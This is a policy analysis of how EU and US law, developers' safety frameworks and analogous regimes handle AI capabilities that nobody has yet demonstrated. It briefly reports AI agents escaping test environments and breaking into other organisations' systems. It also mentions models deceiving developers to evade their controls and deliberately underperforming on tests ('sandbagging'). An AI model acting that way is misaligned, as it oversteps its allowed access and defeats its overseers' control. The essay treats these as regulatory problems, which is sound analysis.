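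The science behind a law can also change after the law is passed. In an example Carey takes from the legal scholars King and Thornhill, the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned whether fishermen should be catching the large fish, since removing them left a genetically poorer stock. A risk tier that looks prudent now could likewise turn out to be based on the wrong measure.

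Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, finds a related problem in the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. She argues that this definition assumes people can foresee the harm and reasonably assign it a probability, which they often can't do for general-purpose models. The Code partly addresses this by accepting verbal estimates such as "moderate" in place of numbers, but someone must still foresee a harm to estimate its probability. Khutsishvili overstates the contrast between the Code and approaches that plan for several possible futures, because the Code's timeline estimates and unreached tiers involve a little of that planning.

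Another complaint, from Hacker and colleagues, is that the word "specific" in the definition of systemic risk is ambiguous. It could mean that only the most advanced models pose that category of risk, in which case hardly anything would qualify, since older models can also help with hacking or disinformation. Or it could mean that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even if others share it, which would include mundane skills such as writing text. They would like a reading that broad, but they conclude that the law supports one in between, where the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

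This is no great obstacle when a capability first appears in a leading model, because a new danger is almost by definition greater there. It is a bigger obstacle when people discover a capability late. Suppose that nobody notices the typing trick for three years, by which time many ordinary models can do it. The risk may be severe, but it is no longer specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem", since a model can stop meeting the definition when better ones arrive, even if it is as dangerous and as widely used as before. The compute presumption reduces the problem for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer could still contest its model's classification.

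Hacker and colleagues contrast this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform keeps these duties even if a rival builds a more advanced one. The researchers would separate what counts as a systemic risk from the practical question of which developers should have extra duties. This seems sensible, because the law could still concentrate on the leading models, where new capabilities are most likely to appear first, without implying that a danger stops being systemic once it becomes common.

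### Keeping the rules up to date

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter knew that its open-ended duties would depend on a capable regulator. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier developments and work out their implications for the office. They said the staff were excellent but few, and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They wanted a foresight unit of people with strong technical records and supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

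Such a unit would fill a gap, because a company sees surprises mainly in its own models, whereas the AI Office receives reports from many companies. It could notice that three of them had found the same odd behaviour and tell the others to test for it. It could also question a company whose tiers were too far apart or whose forecasts were always late. The unit would help less with a capability that nobody had found, although staff with time to read widely might have come across the literature on typing.

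The chairs also proposed reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time given how fast models' hacking skills have been improving. The AI Office could fill some of the gap with guidance, as could the taskforce of signatories it chairs. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July 2026 the taskforce discussed how information about the use and behaviour of released models could support monitoring and risk assessment and complement tests done before release. That makes sense if many capabilities appear only in use.

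Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but as of November 2026 it was still 10²⁵ FLOP. The chairs had drafted the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and suggested raising it, adding measures of capability, or making the presumption easier to contest.

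A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on the models most likely to develop new capabilities. But providers of models just below it would no longer automatically have to search for undiscovered capabilities, which some of those models may have. The Commission can still designate those models individually, so raising the threshold is defensible if the AI Office has enough staff to notice when one of them needs attention.

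### Models that are still in testing

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement may be politically difficult. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US government might treat it as an attack on American commercial interests (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

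The first major dispute is about models that companies had not released. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office considered the documents both companies provided voluntarily insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover external evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

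On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identifies the central question as whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

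Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover capabilities that haven't been demonstrated, and they have a good textual argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Khutsishvili reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a model in testing falls outside the definition, the duties that depend on the definition don't apply to it.

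The opposing argument is that a company can fail in its duty to assess risks while it is still doing internal research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as such a failure. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models may fall under the Act even if nobody outside the company ever uses them. Recital 110 offers some support, since it describes systemic risks as arising throughout a model's lifecycle.

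The Act also exempts the development of AI systems, meaning complete products and not just the models inside them, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Such testing is a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and the authorities' prior approval. This exception may not settle whether the Act covers an agent that breaks out, because the agent has reached the real world without anyone arranging a trial there.

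The Code is clearer than the Act. Its signatories, who include both companies, recognise that they should assess risks during development as well as after release. They commit to lighter tests at chosen points, such as stages of training, and to a full assessment before release. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it helps companies follow. If the Act doesn't cover a model in testing, breaking a commitment about that model may not be an offence.

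The lawyers' reading seems the more natural one for a model that a company uses only for research and never intends to release. It is less convincing for a model the company plans to release. A developer can't complete a risk assessment before release without examining the unreleased model, so the Act must at least affect how the developer does that work. It is much less certain whether the Act also makes the developer liable for an accident before release.

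The answer matters a great deal for new capabilities because a developer's own staff usually have the first chance to see them, as they did with Mythos Preview and the weaknesses in cryptography. On the narrower reading, the AI Office could learn of such a capability only when the developer chose to disclose it or prepared to put the model on the market.

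## What do US laws and developers' safety frameworks require?

In the United States, the binding rules on catastrophic risks from advanced models come from the states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. All three laws expressly cover a developer's own use of a model it has not released, while in Europe it is still disputed whether the rules cover such use. But the state laws cover only a few ways a model could cause a disaster, and they let developers decide what to test for and which results should worry them.

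### California's definition of a catastrophic risk

SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Nearly everything in SB 53 depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which has three parts:

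1. The risk must be foreseeable and material.
2. It must be a risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model must do one of three things. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user.

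A risk must meet all three conditions. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the amount of harm and the routes to it as if any one were enough, which would make the law far broader than it is.

The word "foreseeable" helps cover capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. If a developer has good reason to think its next model will be able to guide a novice through making a virus, the risk is foreseeable even though no model has done it. New York's original bill had a narrower test, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A disaster with a 2 per cent chance of happening can be foreseeable without being probable.

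SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or specify who must be able to foresee the risk. If courts ask what a careful developer would have anticipated, as they often do with this word, a company could not avoid the law by failing to think about a danger, but it could still avoid it if the danger isn't on the law's list.

### Running the typing trick through the definition

Suppose the company in the earlier example has a model that can work out passwords from the sound of typing on recorded calls. Whether California's definition covers this depends on what happens next.

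| What happens | Listed route | Is it a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A gang has the model recover a bank's passwords, then steals $1.5 billion itself | None | Probably not |
| An AI agent recovers the passwords and steals $1.5 billion with nobody supervising it | Cyberattack or theft without oversight | Yes, if it was foreseeable |
| The same agent takes $150,000 from each of 10,000 customers of different banks over a year | Theft without oversight | Probably not, unless a court treats the thefts as a single incident |

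Oddly, the definition in the first row counts expert-level help with building a weapon but not with robbing a bank. SB 53's legislative findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of malicious use and malfunction, yet the definition covers hacking only when no human meaningfully oversees it. On a plain reading, it would not cover a person who asks Claude Mythos Preview for an exploit and then uses it. A court could narrow this gap by deciding that a criminal who types one instruction and leaves the model to work unattended is not providing meaningful oversight.

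There is also an exception for information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere. If an academic had published the typing trick, the exception would probably cover a model that only explained it. It is less clear that the exception would cover a model that listens to a call and produces the password, because the password is not in the paper.

The definition limits the kinds of harm more than the methods. Helping someone make a pathogen in a completely new way still counts as help with a biological weapon, so the law applies even if the developer never named the technique. But suppose a government used a model to identify people who post anonymously, and then killed 60 of them. The harm would be large enough, and somebody might well have foreseen it, but it wouldn't fit any of the three routes.

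### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must write and publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and decides when to update the framework. It must set its own thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to look for dangers outside the definition of catastrophic risk, estimate when a future model will cross a threshold, or leave a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice asks for these estimates and safety margins, and for some open-ended testing.

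The developer must then comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered. The duty to comply gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to "consider" open-ended testing is far harder to break than a promise to do 200 hours of it on every model.

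SB 53 is better at getting developers to disclose information about unreleased models. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Officials could therefore learn of a new capability before the public can use the model, but the summary might still come too late. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than three months after its staff began using it, so a quarterly summary could have arrived after the announcement.

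Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened, including deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

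A team that discovers an alarming new skill during a test therefore has no incident to report. This rule also did not require Anthropic and OpenAI to disclose the weaknesses in cryptography they announced in December 2026, because those would not have counted as incidents. Even the AI agents' escapes from test environments in summer 2026 would count only if they caused enough harm or involved a kind of deception the rule covers.

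The same definition limits the new whistleblower protection. That protection covers employees who work on critical safety incidents and reasonably believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee worried about the tool for identifying anonymous authors would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

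California's frontier AI law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The law doesn't require a similar review of the dangers listed under "catastrophic risk", although these could change just as fast. The legislature can amend that list at any time.

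### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the "probable consequence" test with a nearly verbatim copy of California's definition. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same definition. All three states' laws would therefore treat the typing trick the same way.

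The states differ more in how they could notice that the definition is missing something.

| State | Who reviews the law | What the review covers | First review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Technology | Which models and developers the law applies to | 1 January 2027 |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Any part of the law | 2028 |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency | Any part of the law | 1 January 2029 |

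New York's office can also create new reporting requirements without new legislation if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It probably couldn't use this power to add a fourth route to the definition, but it might be able to require developers to report unexpected capabilities. That would be easier than amending the law in either of the other two states.

Illinois has gone further on checking compliance by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. However, the law firm Akerman points out that the auditors will determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols, and that the law does not let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. An auditor could correctly report that the company with the typing trick had complied because it ran every test in its framework, even if the framework, and therefore the audit, didn't cover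 sound.

### What the frameworks promise

The laws mostly enforce whatever developers have written down, so their effect on undemonstrated capabilities depends on the developers' frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover finding, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the whole process. They gave each company a score on each criterion, with quotations from its framework, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

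Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and hacking, and don't set out a process for detecting other risks. Yet the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described the challenge for such frameworks as "preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged".

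These numbers need careful interpretation. The benchmark comes from earlier work by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the study's authors, and it measures companies against the kind of assurance that other industries took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company could spend months on open-ended testing without ever promising to. That is a good defence of the company, but a state still can't enforce a practice that the company never wrote down.

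Companies could improve by copying their competitors. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, but only 47 per cent on finding risks. It would find very little to copy on unknown risks.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability of models to act on their own. It also promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped this search as a separate commitment and cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

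The revision also sets criteria for adding a category to the list. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new (people couldn't cause it with older tools), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A second list covers areas that need more research before they can meet these criteria, such as "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

OpenAI also uses these criteria to justify keeping its list short, which is reasonable. Crossing a threshold can delay a product, so a company wants thresholds only where there is a serious danger and a test that tracks it. If it gave equal attention to forty speculative risks, it might test for biological weapons less carefully. But nobody can measure a capability they haven't thought of, so an unforeseen capability can't meet the criteria. The criteria work well for deciding what to do about a danger that someone has already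 identified, but the search for unknown unknowns could have identified new ones.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. Staff take a field such as hacking, work out how a model could cause severe harm in it, and identify the minimum capability the model would need. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to a list that already covered weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. It can add more fields, but only after somebody has described how a model could cause harm in them.

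Anthropic has published two safety frameworks, and it matters which one a reader consults. In its system card for Mythos Preview, the company applied its voluntary framework to four risks and treated hacking separately. The framework it published in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 does cover hacking, and this is the one the state would naturally enforce. A company could keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where breaking them may lead only to some embarrassment.

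Companies can also weaken their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some had made their commitments vaguer or less demanding over time without a clear justification. California's law should help, because it requires a large developer to publish and explain any material change within 30 days. But the developer doesn't need permission to make the change, so it could remove a promise to look for unknown risks as long as it gave a reason.

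### SB 53 after its first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most detailed assessment of the law so far. Its writers know the law very well, but they are not entirely independent. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the California report that recommended this approach. Another writer has since joined Anthropic, and a third now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

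They present SB 53 mainly as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies claim. On this view, the first version of the law can miss some dangers without being a great failure, because legislators can use the information it produces to decide what to add.

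This argument would be more convincing if the law required information about dangers outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. The disclosures, the internal-use summaries and most of the incident reports all concern risks within that definition. A legislator who reads them all will learn a lot about weapons, autonomous hacking and loss of control but may learn nothing about other dangers, so the evidence will tend to support the existing list.

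Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. That last capability falls outside the definition, even though researchers often discuss it and companies test for it. A model that speeds up the design of its successor is not, by doing so, building a weapon, committing a crime or evading anyone's control, so California's law would apply only to what the successor might do.

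Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework. California can punish false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It can also receive reports from whistleblowers, but it has no equivalent of Illinois's audits.

The public can't yet judge how well the reporting works. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will start publishing anonymised incident totals only in 2027. There are good security reasons for some of this secrecy, but outside experts who might recognise an odd pattern in the reports will not see them.

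### Having to prove an imminent risk

The state laws require developers to publish and report information, but don't give officials a general power to stop a release. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico obtained in October 2026, would create that power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

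The federal draft uses the same amounts of harm as California's SB 53, but it would let the government act only if the "imminent" requirement is met. In SB 53, imminence only shortens the deadline for reporting an incident.

The government would also have to prove its own case in court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would need to petition a federal court with a detailed argument separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm that could result from not issuing an order.

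Anthropic had proposed a lower bar in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Quartz (2026) reports that this proposal also counted AI-accelerated AI development as a catastrophic risk. A risk can be significant without being imminent, so the October draft is a retreat from the June proposal, at least on paper. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, saying that the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law. Cimino also promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

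There is a case for a high bar, because blocking a model is about the most drastic thing a government can do to a developer, and officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike. Hashim is very critical of the draft, though he credits it with useful provisions on containment failures and automated AI research. He thinks fear of such abuse explains the high bar, since the executive branch has already targeted Anthropic. Requiring a judge's approval seems a sensible protection against abuse, but the judge could provide it while applying the June test.

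Imminence is a particularly bad test for an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. If criminals would probably need eight months to build an attack with the weights, the harm is not imminent on the day of the release, and by the time it is, the weights will have been copied too widely to recall.

If a capability had been demonstrated, the Commerce Department would have a test result, but it would still need to show that somebody was likely to use the capability soon. AISI's results on Mythos Preview, which came from networks without active defenders, might not have been enough. If the capability were latent, the department would have only grounds for suspicion, such as a model completing most of the steps in an attack, and a court would not have to defer to the department's judgement.

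It could rarely win a case about a foreseen capability, because a model that can't yet spread an attack from bank to bank does not pose an imminent risk of doing so, even if next year's model very likely will. A lawyer also can't write a detailed petition about a capability that nobody has conceived of.

The draft is much stricter than European law in this respect. In the Pfizer case, the court upheld the ban even though the EU's own scientists had found no immediate risk. Under an imminence test, that finding would have counted heavily against the ban.

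The draft would also make the gap harder to fill later. Hashim reports that it would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. New York's office would presumably lose its power to add reporting requirements. The government could not use the new law to address a new kind of danger unless Congress amended it.

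## How do other fields regulate hazards that have not yet appeared?

Officials in other fields have had to write rules for dangers that nobody had yet seen. US officials review experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous before scientists carry them out, and they can put a financial company under extra supervision while it is still healthy. European product liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred. It makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, sometimes even when they did not know of the danger.

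### Experiments that might create a more dangerous pathogen

Biologists sometimes alter a virus or bacterium to learn what would make it more infectious or deadly. In this "gain-of-function" research, the dangerous version doesn't exist until the experiment succeeds, so a rule covering only existing organisms would come too late. The US policy of May 2024 therefore covered experiments that scientists could expect to have dangerous results. According to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, work fell into one of the policy's two categories if it involved a listed agent or toxin and either produced, or was "reasonably anticipated" to produce, one of several outcomes, such as increased transmissibility. The other category was for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

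The U.S. Government defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the relevant science would expect it to have a non-trivial likelihood, even if they weren't confident it would happen. Outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. Under the government's implementation guidance, the project's lead scientist, a review committee at her institution and the agency funding the work all took part in the assessment. They could rely on what they knew about the organism and similar experiments, and nobody had to demonstrate the danger first.

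There was little chance to see whether this policy would work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

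The replacement appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue their guidance, and the suspension continues until they have issued it and the new reviews are in place. A suspension that should have lasted about four months could therefore last twenty. Such delays are a real drawback of acting first and working out the rules later, and they hold up harmless projects too.

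The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if it could also do serious damage to society. The outcomes include making an organism resistant to drugs, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct organism. A footnote adds mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody is known to have made one, so the policy covers a hazard that has not yet appeared.

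*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. This closes a loophole, because a scientist could also make an unlisted microbe dangerous. But the policy still relies on a list, now of seven outcomes. It also doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates research agencies may not fund from research they may fund after a review. Careful biologists could easily disagree about whether a 5 per cent chance is substantial.

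The lead scientist must state in writing whether her project falls into either group. If it might, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution weigh the project's risks and benefits. An independent body then has 90 days to advise the funding agency on research that could have a dangerous outcome. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists reported no danger. One critic in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

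The policy's rules for unexpected dangers are probably its most useful feature for AI regulation. Scientists must keep reassessing their work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unanticipated danger can lose federal funding for up to five years. California's SB 53, by contrast, doesn't count an alarming new capability found in testing as an incident that developers must report.

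An AI developer could have a similar duty to pause and report within a day. Nobody would have to name the capability in advance, so the duty would cover the typing trick, but only once somebody at the company noticed it.

The forecasting part of the policy is harder to copy. A biology experiment usually involves a particular organism and a stated aim, whereas a company trains a general-purpose model to get better at almost everything. Suppose experts list 40 dangerous skills and give each a 2 per cent chance of appearing in the next model. Most people would call each one highly unlikely, so none would trigger a review. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one will appear is 55 per cent. An AI rule would have to specify whether experts should consider each skill separately or all of them together. A rule that considers them separately might cover very little, while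 one that considers them together would cover nearly every large training run.

The government also has less leverage over AI companies, which pay to train their own models. The pathogen policy works mainly through federal grants, and according to its text, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a reviewer could know all of them, which is impossible with biology laboratories.

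Even this policy doesn't ban purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. It would cover a plan to make such an organism in a laboratory. For the computational research it doesn't ban, the government has chosen to monitor AI's effects on biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

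### MetLife and the likelihood of failure

In 2008 the US government rescued the insurer AIG because it feared what AIG's collapse would do to other companies. Congress then created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators, and let it designate companies other than banks as systemically important. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the designated companies. The legal test is whether "material financial distress" at a company could threaten the country's financial stability, so the council can designate a company while it is still healthy.

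In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, the biggest US life insurer, and MetLife sued. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer agreed that MetLife was the kind of company the law covered but overturned the designation. She read the council's own guidance as committing it to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but the council had assumed that MetLife would fail, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2016) explains. Collyer also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

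Her complaint has some merit. If a regulator assumes that a harm will happen, any precaution will seem worthwhile if it would prevent the harm and costs less than the harm would, however unlikely the harm really is.

The council appealed. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) argued that the law accounts for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises, and that the council's guidance had never promised to estimate the likelihood of distress. This is also a good argument. AIG still had high credit ratings in the months before its rescue, so an estimate made in a calm year would probably have been wrongly reassuring. A public estimate that an insurer might fail could also frighten its customers into leaving. The government later dropped the appeal, and no higher court decided who was right.

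The council has since changed its position on likelihood more than once.

| Date | Event | Must the council assess the likelihood of distress? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | First guidance | Disputed in the MetLife case |
| 2016 | Collyer's ruling | Yes, because the guidance committed the council to it |
| 2019 | New guidance | Yes, along with costs and benefits |
| 2023 | Replacement guidance | No |
| March 2026 | Proposed guidance | Yes, along with costs and benefits |

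The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes the latest proposal as consistent with both the 2019 guidance and the MetLife ruling. Orrick (2026), another law firm, notes that the council would first look at risky activities across the market, and designate a company only if that did not deal with the risk. The U.S. Treasury adds that companies would get an "off-ramp" before designation. In July, the council was still working to finalise the guidance, according to the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the council's September meeting, mentions votes on the budget and minutes but none on the guidance.

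The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform and its allies argue that the new proposal would weaken the council's power to designate companies and make threats more likely to go unaddressed. They have a point, because a company could challenge the council's estimate in court, just as MetLife challenged the council for not making one.

AI legislators could still borrow the idea of choosing which companies to regulate before anything goes wrong. This suits an industry with a few very large developers, and the EU's compute threshold already does something similar. Legislators could also follow the council in preferring to regulate activities, for instance by setting conditions for publishing the weights of any sufficiently capable model, whichever company made it. This would help when a small company copies a capability that first appeared at a large one.

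The likelihood requirement would be much harder to apply to AI. A regulator can judge whether an insurer might fail by examining its accounts, credit rating and bond prices, and by comparing it with insurers that have failed. There is no comparable record of AI models causing catastrophes, so a regulator that had to estimate the probability of each dangerous capability before acting could hardly ever act on an unforeseen one.

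MetLife's victory also doesn't mean that US regulators must always produce such an estimate, because Collyer relied heavily on the council's failure to follow its own guidance. An AI regulator should therefore be careful about what it promises. It could promise to explain what testers had found, how severe the harm would be and what its measure would cost, none of which requires inventing a probability.

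The repeated changes also point to a risk in Schrepel's proposal to let officials change technical rules for AI quickly. The council could change its guidance without a new law, and it used this freedom to reverse itself. The test may change again with the next administration.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new liability rules for products, expressly including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A person who suffers damage must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

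Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. The directive thus takes into account capabilities that a product did not have when somebody bought it.

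Suppose a family buys an AI assistant to organise the files on its computer. Eight months later, an update makes the assistant much better at working unsupervised, and one night it deletes ten years of family photographs. The company could answer the family's claim in three ways:

1. It could deny that the assistant was defective. This would be difficult, because people are entitled to expect that such a product won't destroy their files, and the court can take the new ability into account.
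2. It could argue that the defect did not exist when the family bought the assistant. Manufacturers can normally use this defence, but not when the defect comes from software or updates within their control.
3. It could try to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

A product's ability to learn makes it easier to show that the product is defective, and the rule on updates removes the most obvious excuse. Manufacturers can still use the development-risk defence, but it is narrower than it looks because the directive refers to the state of knowledge when the product was released or while the manufacturer controlled it. If scientists learn how to find the problem six months after release, a company that can still update the product will struggle to rely on what scientists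 knew at release.

Because the standard is "objective", a company can't escape liability just because its own staff hadn't thought of something. If an academic had already published the typing trick, a developer would have trouble proving that nobody could have discovered it. A developer that stopped after ten test runs would probably have the same trouble with a latent capability that a thousand runs would have revealed.

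A ruling under the previous directive, which had a very similar defence, shows how a court could treat a risk that is known but can't be detected. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court in London heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but at first they had no screening test to identify which bags. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known.

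Developers and their critics could both cite this ruling. Everybody in the industry knows that a new model may have capabilities its developer hasn't found. If that general knowledge is enough to defeat the defence, the defence is almost worthless for AI. But the doctors knew which infection to worry about, so the case is much closer to a foreseen capability than to an unforeseen one. On this narrower reading, which seems the better one, the defence would still protect a developer from liability for a kind of danger that nobody had conceived of. The ruling is an English judgment, so it doesn't bind courts in the EU.

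The defence is also difficult to apply to AI because often only the developer can study an unreleased model closely. Many independent scientists can study a medicine or a chemical, so what they know is a fair standard for the manufacturer. If the main AI developers avoid looking for a type of danger, the objective state of knowledge may not include it, and the defence would reward them for not looking. Independent evaluators with good access would make the standard much more demanding.

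### Which countries may drop the defence

Any EU country may remove the development-risk defence, within limits. It can keep existing rules that do so if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. It can introduce new ones only for specific categories of products, and only if it shows that they serve the public interest and go no further than necessary, then waits up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A country could therefore try to make developers of general-purpose models liable even for dangers that science could not have discovered.

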